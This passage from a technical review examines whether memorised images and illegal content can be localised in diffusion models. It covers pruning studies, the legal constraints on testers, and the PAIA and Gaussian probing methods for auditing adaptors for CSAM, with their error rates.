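Both studies checked for copying with text prompts. Hintersdorf and all four co-authors of *Finding NeMo* later joined another researcher to test whether the images had really gone. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, gave the pruned models other text embeddings, which are the vectors that the denoiser normally receives from the text encoder. They counted an image as reproducible if at least one of ten generated pictures had a similarity above 0.7 to the training image. These are the results for verbatim images in Stable Diffusion 1.4:

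| Model and images | Reproducible with original prompts (%) | Reproducible with other text embeddings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model, memorised images | 98 | – |
| After NeMo, memorised images | 20 | 99 |
| After Wanda pruning, memorised images | 0 | 72 |
| Unmodified model, control images | 0 | 0 |

The control images came from the training data, but the model had not memorised them. They matter because a suitable embedding might make a model draw almost any picture, even one it had not stored. The researchers acknowledge that this becomes possible with a much longer search. Within their search limit, the control images stayed at 0 per cent in this comparison and reached only 2 per cent in another test. The pruned models must therefore have kept information that made the memorised images much easier to reproduce.

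The pattern was similar in Stable Diffusion 2.0, where the share rose from 6 to 100 per cent after NeMo and from 0 to 53 per cent after Wanda pruning. Removing 10 per cent of the weights by Wanda score, instead of 1 per cent, removed the images but badly damaged the model's other pictures.

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that pruning had blocked the path from the original prompt to the image without removing the image from the model. This agrees with the earlier description of NeMo's neurons as triggers. They also argue that the memorised images are not local and support this with three tests.

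The first test measured the distances between 100 text embeddings that all reproduced the same image. The embeddings were spread more widely than random ones, so inputs other than the original caption can trigger the image from many places in the embedding space. But all 100 inputs could still reach the same small group of weights, so this test provides little evidence about where the model stores the image.

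The second test compared the model's activations for these embeddings, always starting from the same noise. The activations differed about as much as those for 100 prompts that produce different memorised images, although they were slightly more alike in the layers that Wanda uses. The model can therefore produce the same image through very different activations. However, the main comparison covered only the first denoising step and measured differences across whole layers, so a few neurons that behaved the same way every time would hardly affect the result.

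In the third test, the researchers compared the weights directly by rerunning each selection method for every embedding and calculating the intersection over union of the selected weights. For Wanda, the overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. An overlap of 0.6 means that two selections of 100 weights share 75. For NeMo, the overlap was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others. NeMo's score is high partly because it usually selected nothing in three of the seven layers, and two empty selections count as perfect agreement.

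In both methods, different selections for the same image were about as similar as selections for different images. This makes it hard to claim that the selected weights are specific to one image. The result is still compatible with Chavhan and colleagues' finding that memorised images share a group of weights. Both could be true if the methods find weights that help the model copy images in general, while the details of each image are spread more widely.

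The two methods also located the weights in different places. NeMo found most of them in the first of its seven layers, whereas Wanda found some in every layer it examined. Some disagreement is expected because the methods work on different types of layer, but neither result alone is enough to show where the model stores an image.

### Retraining the whole model

If no small set of weights holds the image, a repair may have to change the whole network. Kowalczuk and colleagues retrained all the model's weights so that embeddings that had triggered a copy would instead produce similar but not identical pictures. They also continued ordinary training on other images to protect the model's general ability.

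After five passes through the training data, other text embeddings could reproduce 2 per cent of the memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 39 per cent after SISS, an existing method for removing individual training images. The Fréchet Inception Distance improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the reproducible share fell to 6 per cent.

The researchers see this success as further evidence against localisation, but retraining all the weights also changes any small group that might hold the content. A stronger comparison would apply the same training only to the weights selected by NeMo or Wanda, and separately to a random set of the same size. The researchers also tried training LoRA adaptors, which failed to remove the images. But an adaptor limits how training can change a weight matrix, so this failure does not show how many of the original weights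 hold an image.

### One image compared with a broad concept

Kowalczuk and colleagues distinguish removing a memorised image from erasing a concept. A developer who removes a copied photograph of a car still wants the model to draw cars, whereas erasing the concept means the model should no longer draw any car. Their results therefore do not settle whether the components for nudity or violence are localised.

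Their experiments support this distinction. ESD and Concept Ablation, two methods designed to erase concepts, left 98 and 97 per cent of the memorised images reproducible, respectively. Neither was designed to remove memorised images, so these results are little evidence of how well they erase nudity. Conversely, an established test that can bring back erased concepts failed to recover the memorised images after pruning.

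The results from CAD and from Bae and colleagues are more relevant to nudity. In both, removing selected parts of the model suppressed most of the detected nudity for ordinary test prompts, but adversarial prompts could still elicit much more of it. These results are consistent with the memorisation study, but they do not show that nudity is distributed in the same way or to the same degree.

*Finding Dori* is directly relevant to an auditor checking whether a model still contains a near-exact copy of a protected photograph. An auditor investigating violent pictures would need separate experiments, because violence covers many different scenes and no single training image represents it.

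### Why the best place to edit may be somewhere else

Successful edits do not settle the dispute about localisation either, because in the language-model study that Nguyen and colleagues cite, edits also worked in layers that causal tracing had not identified.

Suppose the output is A + C, where unit A normally contributes 1 and a later unit, C, contributes 0. Tracing would correctly identify A as the source. But changing C to −1 also brings the output to zero, even though C contributed nothing to the original output. C might even be the better unit to change if A also contributes to harmless content and C does not.

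In a similar case with an image model, Basu and colleagues (2023) found that many U-Net layers carried a style, and edited the one important layer in the text encoder instead. The edit took less than a second and removed styles about as well as slower methods that retrain the model. Like the single-feature method of He and colleagues, it leaves the U-Net's weights unchanged, so it does not show that the U-Net has lost the ability to produce that style.

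### Backup units

The two-unit example at the start assumed that both units are always active. But a backup unit may stay inactive until another unit stops working, so a search of the intact model could miss it. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

The evidence comes mainly from models that produce text. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and reply in text. They silenced the neurons they had found and then searched again, because a single pass can miss backups. They cite earlier work on self-repair in language models. None of this shows how common backup units are in image or audio generators.

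Image generators do provide related evidence, such as the GAN that could draw kitchen windows while its "window" unit was inactive. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran NeMo repeatedly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using new text embeddings and pruning more neurons each time. They found different neurons in each run, and the model could still reproduce the images. The new neurons may already have been active for those embeddings, so the experiment does not prove that they took over from the pruned ones. To test for a true backup, a researcher would keep the prompt and starting noise the same, ablate the first unit, and check whether the second becomes more active. The researcher would also check whether the content disappears only when both units are ablated.

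## Can a model be audited without generating the content?

Ablation, activation patching and most methods of ranking weights require an auditor to prompt for the content, and usually to generate it. For CSAM, this can be a crime even when the purpose is research. Two methods, PAIA and Gaussian probing, instead measure how a model processes noise, without producing a finished picture. PAIA still needs example images of the content, which rules it out for CSAM. Gaussian probing needs no images, but it can show only that someone specialised a model for the content, not which components produce it.

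### What the law allows a tester to do

Suriyakumar and colleagues state that attempting to generate CSAM is illegal in the United States regardless of intent. Their source is a paper on evaluating dangerous AI models, not a statute or a judgment, so an auditor would need legal advice on the exact limits. They also avoided methods that adjust the input noise to make classification easier. The adjusted noise might lead a model to generate CSAM, and a court might treat the adjustment as intent.

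In Britain, making, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM is already illegal, as the government explains in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but models optimised to produce it were not illegal before the Act. Section 72 of the Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition includes programs and information in electronic form, so it appears to cover a LoRA adaptor.

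The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but only some provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF. In its official text from 25 August, the offence was still "prospective" in every part of the United Kingdom, meaning it had not come into force.

The offence has defences for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, for the intelligence services and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. Under a separate exemption, a platform that hosts a user's file without knowing that it is an illegal generator commits no offence if it removes the file promptly once it knows. Automatic screening complicates this, because the section does not specify how certain a platform must be before it "knows".

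For other testers, the Act gives the Secretary of State the power to permit organisations to possess these models for purposes such as testing what they can do. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) says the testing provisions would cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images as well as CSAM. The power does not protect researchers without that permission.

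Tests for non-consensual images of adults also carry legal risk. On 6 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force an offence of creating purported intimate images of adults or requesting their creation. The offence applies when the person shown has not consented, according to a legal overview on Mondaq, so a tester could still work with consenting volunteers. The European Union's bans on AI-generated CSAM and intimate imagery apply from 2 December 2026, The National Law Review reported in July.

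The Internet Watch Foundation (2026), a British organisation that works to remove abuse imagery from the internet, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the totals as 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026 and just over 4,500 in 2025. These totals include only images that analysts assessed, so the number in circulation is probably higher. According to the article, adapting a model to produce such images is already illegal in Britain, but this does not match the August text of the Act.

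### PAIA: comparing a model with its base

*What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing (PAIA), a method for checking whether a shared, fine-tuned model has learned a particular concept, such as a celebrity or a cartoon character. An auditor needs that model, its base model and about ten reference images of the concept.

The auditor adds noise to a reference image and has both models estimate that noise. If someone fine-tuned the model on the same character, its error should be smaller than the base model's. The calibrated error measures the difference:

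calibrated error = E[‖ε_tuned(z_t, p) − ε‖² − ‖ε_base(z_t, p) − ε‖²]

Here z_t is the noisy latent at step t, p is the encoded prompt, ε is the noise the auditor added, and E is the average over the reference images. To compare steps, the researchers divide the result by the base model's error.

In an invented example, the base model's squared error on pictures of a character is 0.20 and the fine-tuned model's is 0.15. The calibrated error is −0.05, or −25 per cent. On unrelated pictures, the errors are 0.20 and 0.21, which gives +5 per cent. The difference suggests that the fine-tuned model has learned the character. The fine-tuned model's error alone would be hard to interpret, because some pictures are easier for any model to denoise.

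The denoiser also needs a prompt, and an auditor often doesn't know the trigger words that the model's creator linked to the concept. Yuan and colleagues collected metadata for 100,200 adaptors on Civitai, a sharing platform, and found that most listed none, so they looked for denoising steps where the prompt's wording matters less.

Late in denoising, cross-attention puts nearly all its weight on the start token, which is the same for every prompt. CLIP processes text from left to right, so this token's vector doesn't depend on the words that follow it, and the rest of the prompt has little influence at this stage. The wording matters most in the early steps, which are also the most useful for recognising a concept because they establish the structure of the picture.

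PAIA therefore uses the base model's cross-attention weights in the first half of the process, when the latent is noisiest, and the fine-tuned weights for everything else. In the second half, it uses all the fine-tuned weights. A separate model writes a caption for each reference image, which PAIA uses as the prompt. An empty prompt worked almost as well.

To decide whether an error is unusual, the auditor measures the same errors for 100 or more images of unrelated concepts and trains an isolation forest on these errors. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random values and treats a point as an outlier if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest. If the errors for the reference images are outliers, the auditor concludes that the model has learned the concept.

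### How well PAIA worked

Yuan and colleagues first tested PAIA on models they had fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They report 320 models, but the groups they describe add up to 240. For models trained on a single concept, PAIA was right in 92 per cent of tests for both celebrities and cartoon characters. The best alternative for celebrities, which optimised prompts and then classified the generated images, reached 75 per cent. For cartoons, a simpler method that used captions of the reference images as prompts reached 79 per cent.

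PAIA was reportedly 18 to 40 times faster than existing methods. This speedup applies when an auditor checks one model for many concepts, because the errors for unrelated images can then be reused. The first concept took about 483 seconds, and each further concept took about 54. Optimising prompts took between 930 and 2,010 seconds, while the simple captioning method took about 75.

The second test used 690 adaptors from Civitai, each checked once for its own concept and once for an unrelated one. These counts follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall:

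| Category | Adaptors | Own concept missed | Unrelated concept flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 174 | 12 | 9 |
| Cartoons | 145 | 5 | 4 |
| Video games | 192 | 5 | 11 |
| Films | 179 | 11 | 15 |

PAIA missed 33 of the 690 concepts and raised 39 false alarms. Many errors involved closely related concepts, such as two characters from the same film. An auditor looking for one protected character could wrongly flag a model trained on a related one. Half of the tests involved a concept that the model had learned, so the share of flags that are correct would be much lower on a platform where the forbidden concept is rare.

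Yuan and colleagues also trained models to link a concept to unrelated trigger words, and PAIA worked at least as well on these models. They did not test models deliberately trained to evade the audit, or several adaptors used together.

PAIA is "image-free" only in the sense that it generates no images. It still has to run the denoiser on noisy versions of real examples. An auditor can collect these from public sources for a cartoon character, but auditing for CSAM would require possessing and processing illegal images, which is the reason Suriyakumar and colleagues give for ruling the method out. An authority that may lawfully hold such images could perhaps use PAIA, but an ordinary platform or research group could not.

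### Gaussian probing step by step

Suriyakumar and colleagues wanted a method that needs neither prompts nor examples of the content. Gaussian probing records how a model with an adaptor responds to random noise:

1. The auditor attaches the adaptor to its base model.
2. The auditor draws a set of random latents, called probes, from a Gaussian distribution, the same kind of noise from which the model normally starts.
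3. The model denoises each probe over 30 steps, while the auditor records activations at selected layers.
4. The auditor averages the activations over all steps and probes. This gives one vector per layer.
5. A linear classifier, which the researchers trained on adaptors with known labels, uses these vectors to predict the adaptor's category.

For m probes and T steps, the average is

Φ = (1/m) Σ_j (1/T) Σ_t H_t(ν_j)

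where H_t(ν_j) is the recorded activation for probe ν_j at step t. In an invented example with two probes and two steps, one entry of the vector has the values 1 and 3 for the first probe and 2 and 6 for the second. The averages over the steps are 2 and 4, so the final value is 3.

The model denoises the latents, but nobody decodes them into pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues treat the process as non-generative because it renders no image, although a single decoder pass would turn a fully denoised latent into one. They leave open whether a court would agree that generation begins only at decoding.

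The researchers justify using activations instead of raw weights with an approximation for small changes:

change in activation ≈ J · Δ

Δ lists the changes that the adaptor makes to the weights, and J gives the rate at which the activation responds to each change. Suppose an activation responds to two weights at rates J = (2, 0). One adaptor changes the weights by (0.1, 0) and another by (0.1, 5). Both change the activation by 0.2, because the second weight has no effect on it. A classifier trained on raw weights would receive very different inputs for the two adaptors, even though they change the activation by the same amount.

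No single layer was best on every measure, so Suriyakumar and colleagues combined several. Combining layers also makes sense if content is spread over many components. For FLUX.1-dev, they recorded activations for both text and image vectors in the first, middle and last thirds of the transformer. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding the text encoder raised the classifier's detection rate for adult-content adaptors by 28 percentage points.

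### The controlled study

The researchers first trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography. They randomly varied the training images, rank, learning rate, number of steps and other settings so that a classifier could not use these settings to tell the two groups apart. They repeated the study for Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, with 1,024 probes per adaptor.

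Another classifier, trained for comparison, used the raw weights, compressed by random projection to 256 numbers per layer. Both methods were almost perfect in ordinary cross-validation, where each adaptor is tested by a classifier that was not trained on it.

This result may reflect an adaptor's training more than what it can draw. The researchers chose the number of training steps from 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, so roughly a quarter of the adaptors were trained for only one step. A single step would probably have little visible effect on a model's pictures. If the classifier identified even these adaptors, it was detecting traces of the training images rather than a new ability.

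In a harder test, the classifier was tested on adaptors made from two entire collections left out of its training, one of ordinary images and one of pornography. Gaussian probing did better than raw weights for SDXL but worse for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev.

### Does the classifier recognise content or a dataset?

Suriyakumar and colleagues suspected that raw weights did well because they revealed which collection of images an adaptor was trained on. That clue could fail for a new adaptor trained on a different collection, so the researchers trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of collections.

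A representation that mainly captures content should separate pornography from ordinary images but not one ordinary collection from another, whereas one that captures the identity of the collection should separate any two collections. The researchers measured the separation with AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

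For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, Gaussian probing scored highly at distinguishing between categories but was close to chance within each category. Raw weights could also distinguish collections within the same category. For SDXL, Gaussian probing appeared to use information about both the category and the collection.

The test supports the claim that Gaussian probing relies more on content for two of the three models, but it does not fully explain why raw weights did better on the collections left out of training. A classifier cannot recognise a collection it was not trained on, so it must have used something the new collection shared with others in its category. This could have been the content or an unrelated property, such as how the images were prepared.

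### The robustness test

Adaptors shared online vary in more ways than those trained for a controlled study. The researchers collected roughly 1,000 SDXL adaptors from Civitai and found that those for adult content were typically trained with a higher rank and learning rate. A classifier given only the overall size of the changes in each layer did about as well as the one trained on raw weights, so the raw-weight classifier could have been relying on how people trained the adaptors.

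To test this, the researchers trained both classifiers on unmodified adaptors and then tested them on adaptors whose changes they had rescaled to the same size in every layer.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC, unmodified adaptors | AUROC, rescaled adaptors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gaussian probing | 0.924 | 0.943 |

Gaussian probing did not depend on the differences in size. The small increase in score after rescaling is not good evidence that rescaling helps, because the score also varies with which adaptors are in each test.

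The rescaled adaptors do not have strictly the same function as the originals, although Suriyakumar and colleagues describe them that way. Reducing an adaptor's changes in one layer to a quarter of their size weakens its effect there, and rescaling each layer by a different factor also changes the balance between layers. The test shows that the classifier still works after rescaling, but it does not show that the adaptors still produce the same pictures.

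It also covers only one kind of manipulation and adult content. The researchers ask anyone who finds another weakness to report it privately before publishing it, so that organisations using the method have time to respond.

### The test on illegal adaptors

The field test used adaptors for ordinary and adult content from Civitai, along with adaptors specialised for CSAM. Authorised organisations held the illegal adaptors throughout, and the researchers did not train or possess any. The researchers withheld details of how they arranged access.

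The classifier found all the illegal adaptors: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. Raw weights did much worse at separating CSAM from the other categories, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87. The researchers attribute this to the small number of illegal examples and the large number of values in the raw-weight vectors.

They used 512 probes per adaptor for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but only four for FLUX.1-dev because of limits on computing and security. Classifiers could not tell apart averages from different sets of probes, which is some evidence that the particular noise matters little.

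The false-positive rates are less clear. The paper's text reports the highest rates for FLUX.1-dev, where the classifier labelled 4.21 per cent of ordinary adaptors and 1.90 per cent of adult-content adaptors as CSAM. The caption to the error figure reports rates of less than 1 per cent for ordinary adaptors on the other two models, and 2 to 4 per cent for adult-content adaptors. The upper end of that range is hard to reconcile with the text's maximum of 1.90 per cent. Some of these adult-content adaptors may also have been trained on illegal images, in which case the classifier labelled them correctly.

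The illegal adaptors also came from a different source than the lawful ones. If the illegal adaptors shared other traits, such as the same makers or training software, the classifier could have used those instead of the content. The controlled study reduces this concern for adult content, but nobody could lawfully repeat it by training adaptors on CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues interpret the field test as evidence that the groups are separable in these data, not that detection would be nearly perfect in practice.

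### What zero misses can prove

Finding every illegal adaptor in a small sample does not rule out a substantial miss rate. If the true miss rate is q, the probability of finding all 18 adaptors is (1 − q)¹⁸, assuming that the adaptors are independent and representative. The one-sided 95 per cent bound is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − q)¹⁸ = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 0.153

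A classifier that misses about 15 per cent of illegal adaptors would therefore still have a 5 per cent chance of finding all 18. The larger samples give tighter bounds:

| Base model | Illegal adaptors tested | Missed | Upper bound on the miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15.3 |
| SDXL | 34 | 0 | 8.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4.0 |

These bounds could be too low if many of the adaptors came from the same few people, because similar adaptors provide less independent evidence. They also do not apply to adaptors altered to avoid detection.

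### Why most flags could be wrong

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when illegal adaptors are rare. Suppose a platform screens 100,000 adaptors, of which 100 are illegal, and the classifier finds all 100. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 lawful adaptors. Only 100 of the 1,099 flags, about 9 per cent, are correct.

| False-positive rate (%) | Lawful adaptors flagged | Illegal adaptors flagged | Correct flags (%) |
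|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 999 | 100 | 9 |
| 4.21 | 4,206 | 100 | 2 |

In the middle row, a platform that deleted every flagged adaptor would remove about ten lawful files for each illegal one. Screening would still help by reducing the number of files to review from 100,000 to 1,099. If a second, independent check then cleared 95 per cent of the flagged lawful files and none of the illegal ones, about 50 false alarms would remain, and two-thirds of the flags would be correct.

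Reviewers could not generate test images for the second check. They could look at the adaptor's description, its uploader's other files and any sample pictures already on the platform, or refer the case to an authorised organisation. Suriyakumar and colleagues also stress the need for human oversight and clear policies to keep automatic screening from becoming censorship.

### What Gaussian probing leaves open

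A positive result applies to the adaptor as a whole. The classifier gives some entries of the activation vectors more importance than others, but this shows only which activations help to distinguish the categories. An auditor could find which layers affect the classifier's score by removing the adaptor's changes from one layer at a time, but linking those layers to illegal images would require evidence about the images themselves.

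The method does not cover merged models or combinations of adaptors, which could produce illegal content even if each part passed the test separately. It also does not establish what a base model could do before fine-tuning. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave base models to future work, partly because labelled examples would be even harder to obtain.

The classifier also needs labelled adaptors for training. For CSAM, somebody must have illegal adaptors and permission to use them, even though an auditor can later apply the classifier without examples. Training on adaptors for adult nudity would avoid this requirement, but it would again rely on a proxy category, and the classifier would still have to distinguish CSAM from lawful pornography. New image models may need new classifiers and different layers. PAIA and Gaussian probing have so far been tested only on image models.

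The table compares what an auditor needs for each family of methods. "Generated outputs" means finished pictures or sounds, including those used to check whether an intervention worked.

| Method | Weights | Prompts for the content | Generated outputs | Examples of the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output testing | No | Yes | Yes | No, unless the detector needs them |
| Ablation and activation patching | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
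| Ranking weights (CAD, ConceptPrune) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the ranking or to check it | No existing examples |
| Sparse autoencoders | Yes | Usually, to find the relevant features | Yes, to check the features' effects | Sometimes, for training |
| PAIA | Yes, including the base model | No, captions or an empty prompt are enough | No | About ten reference images |
| Gaussian probing | Yes, including the base model | No | No | No images, but labelled adaptors for training |
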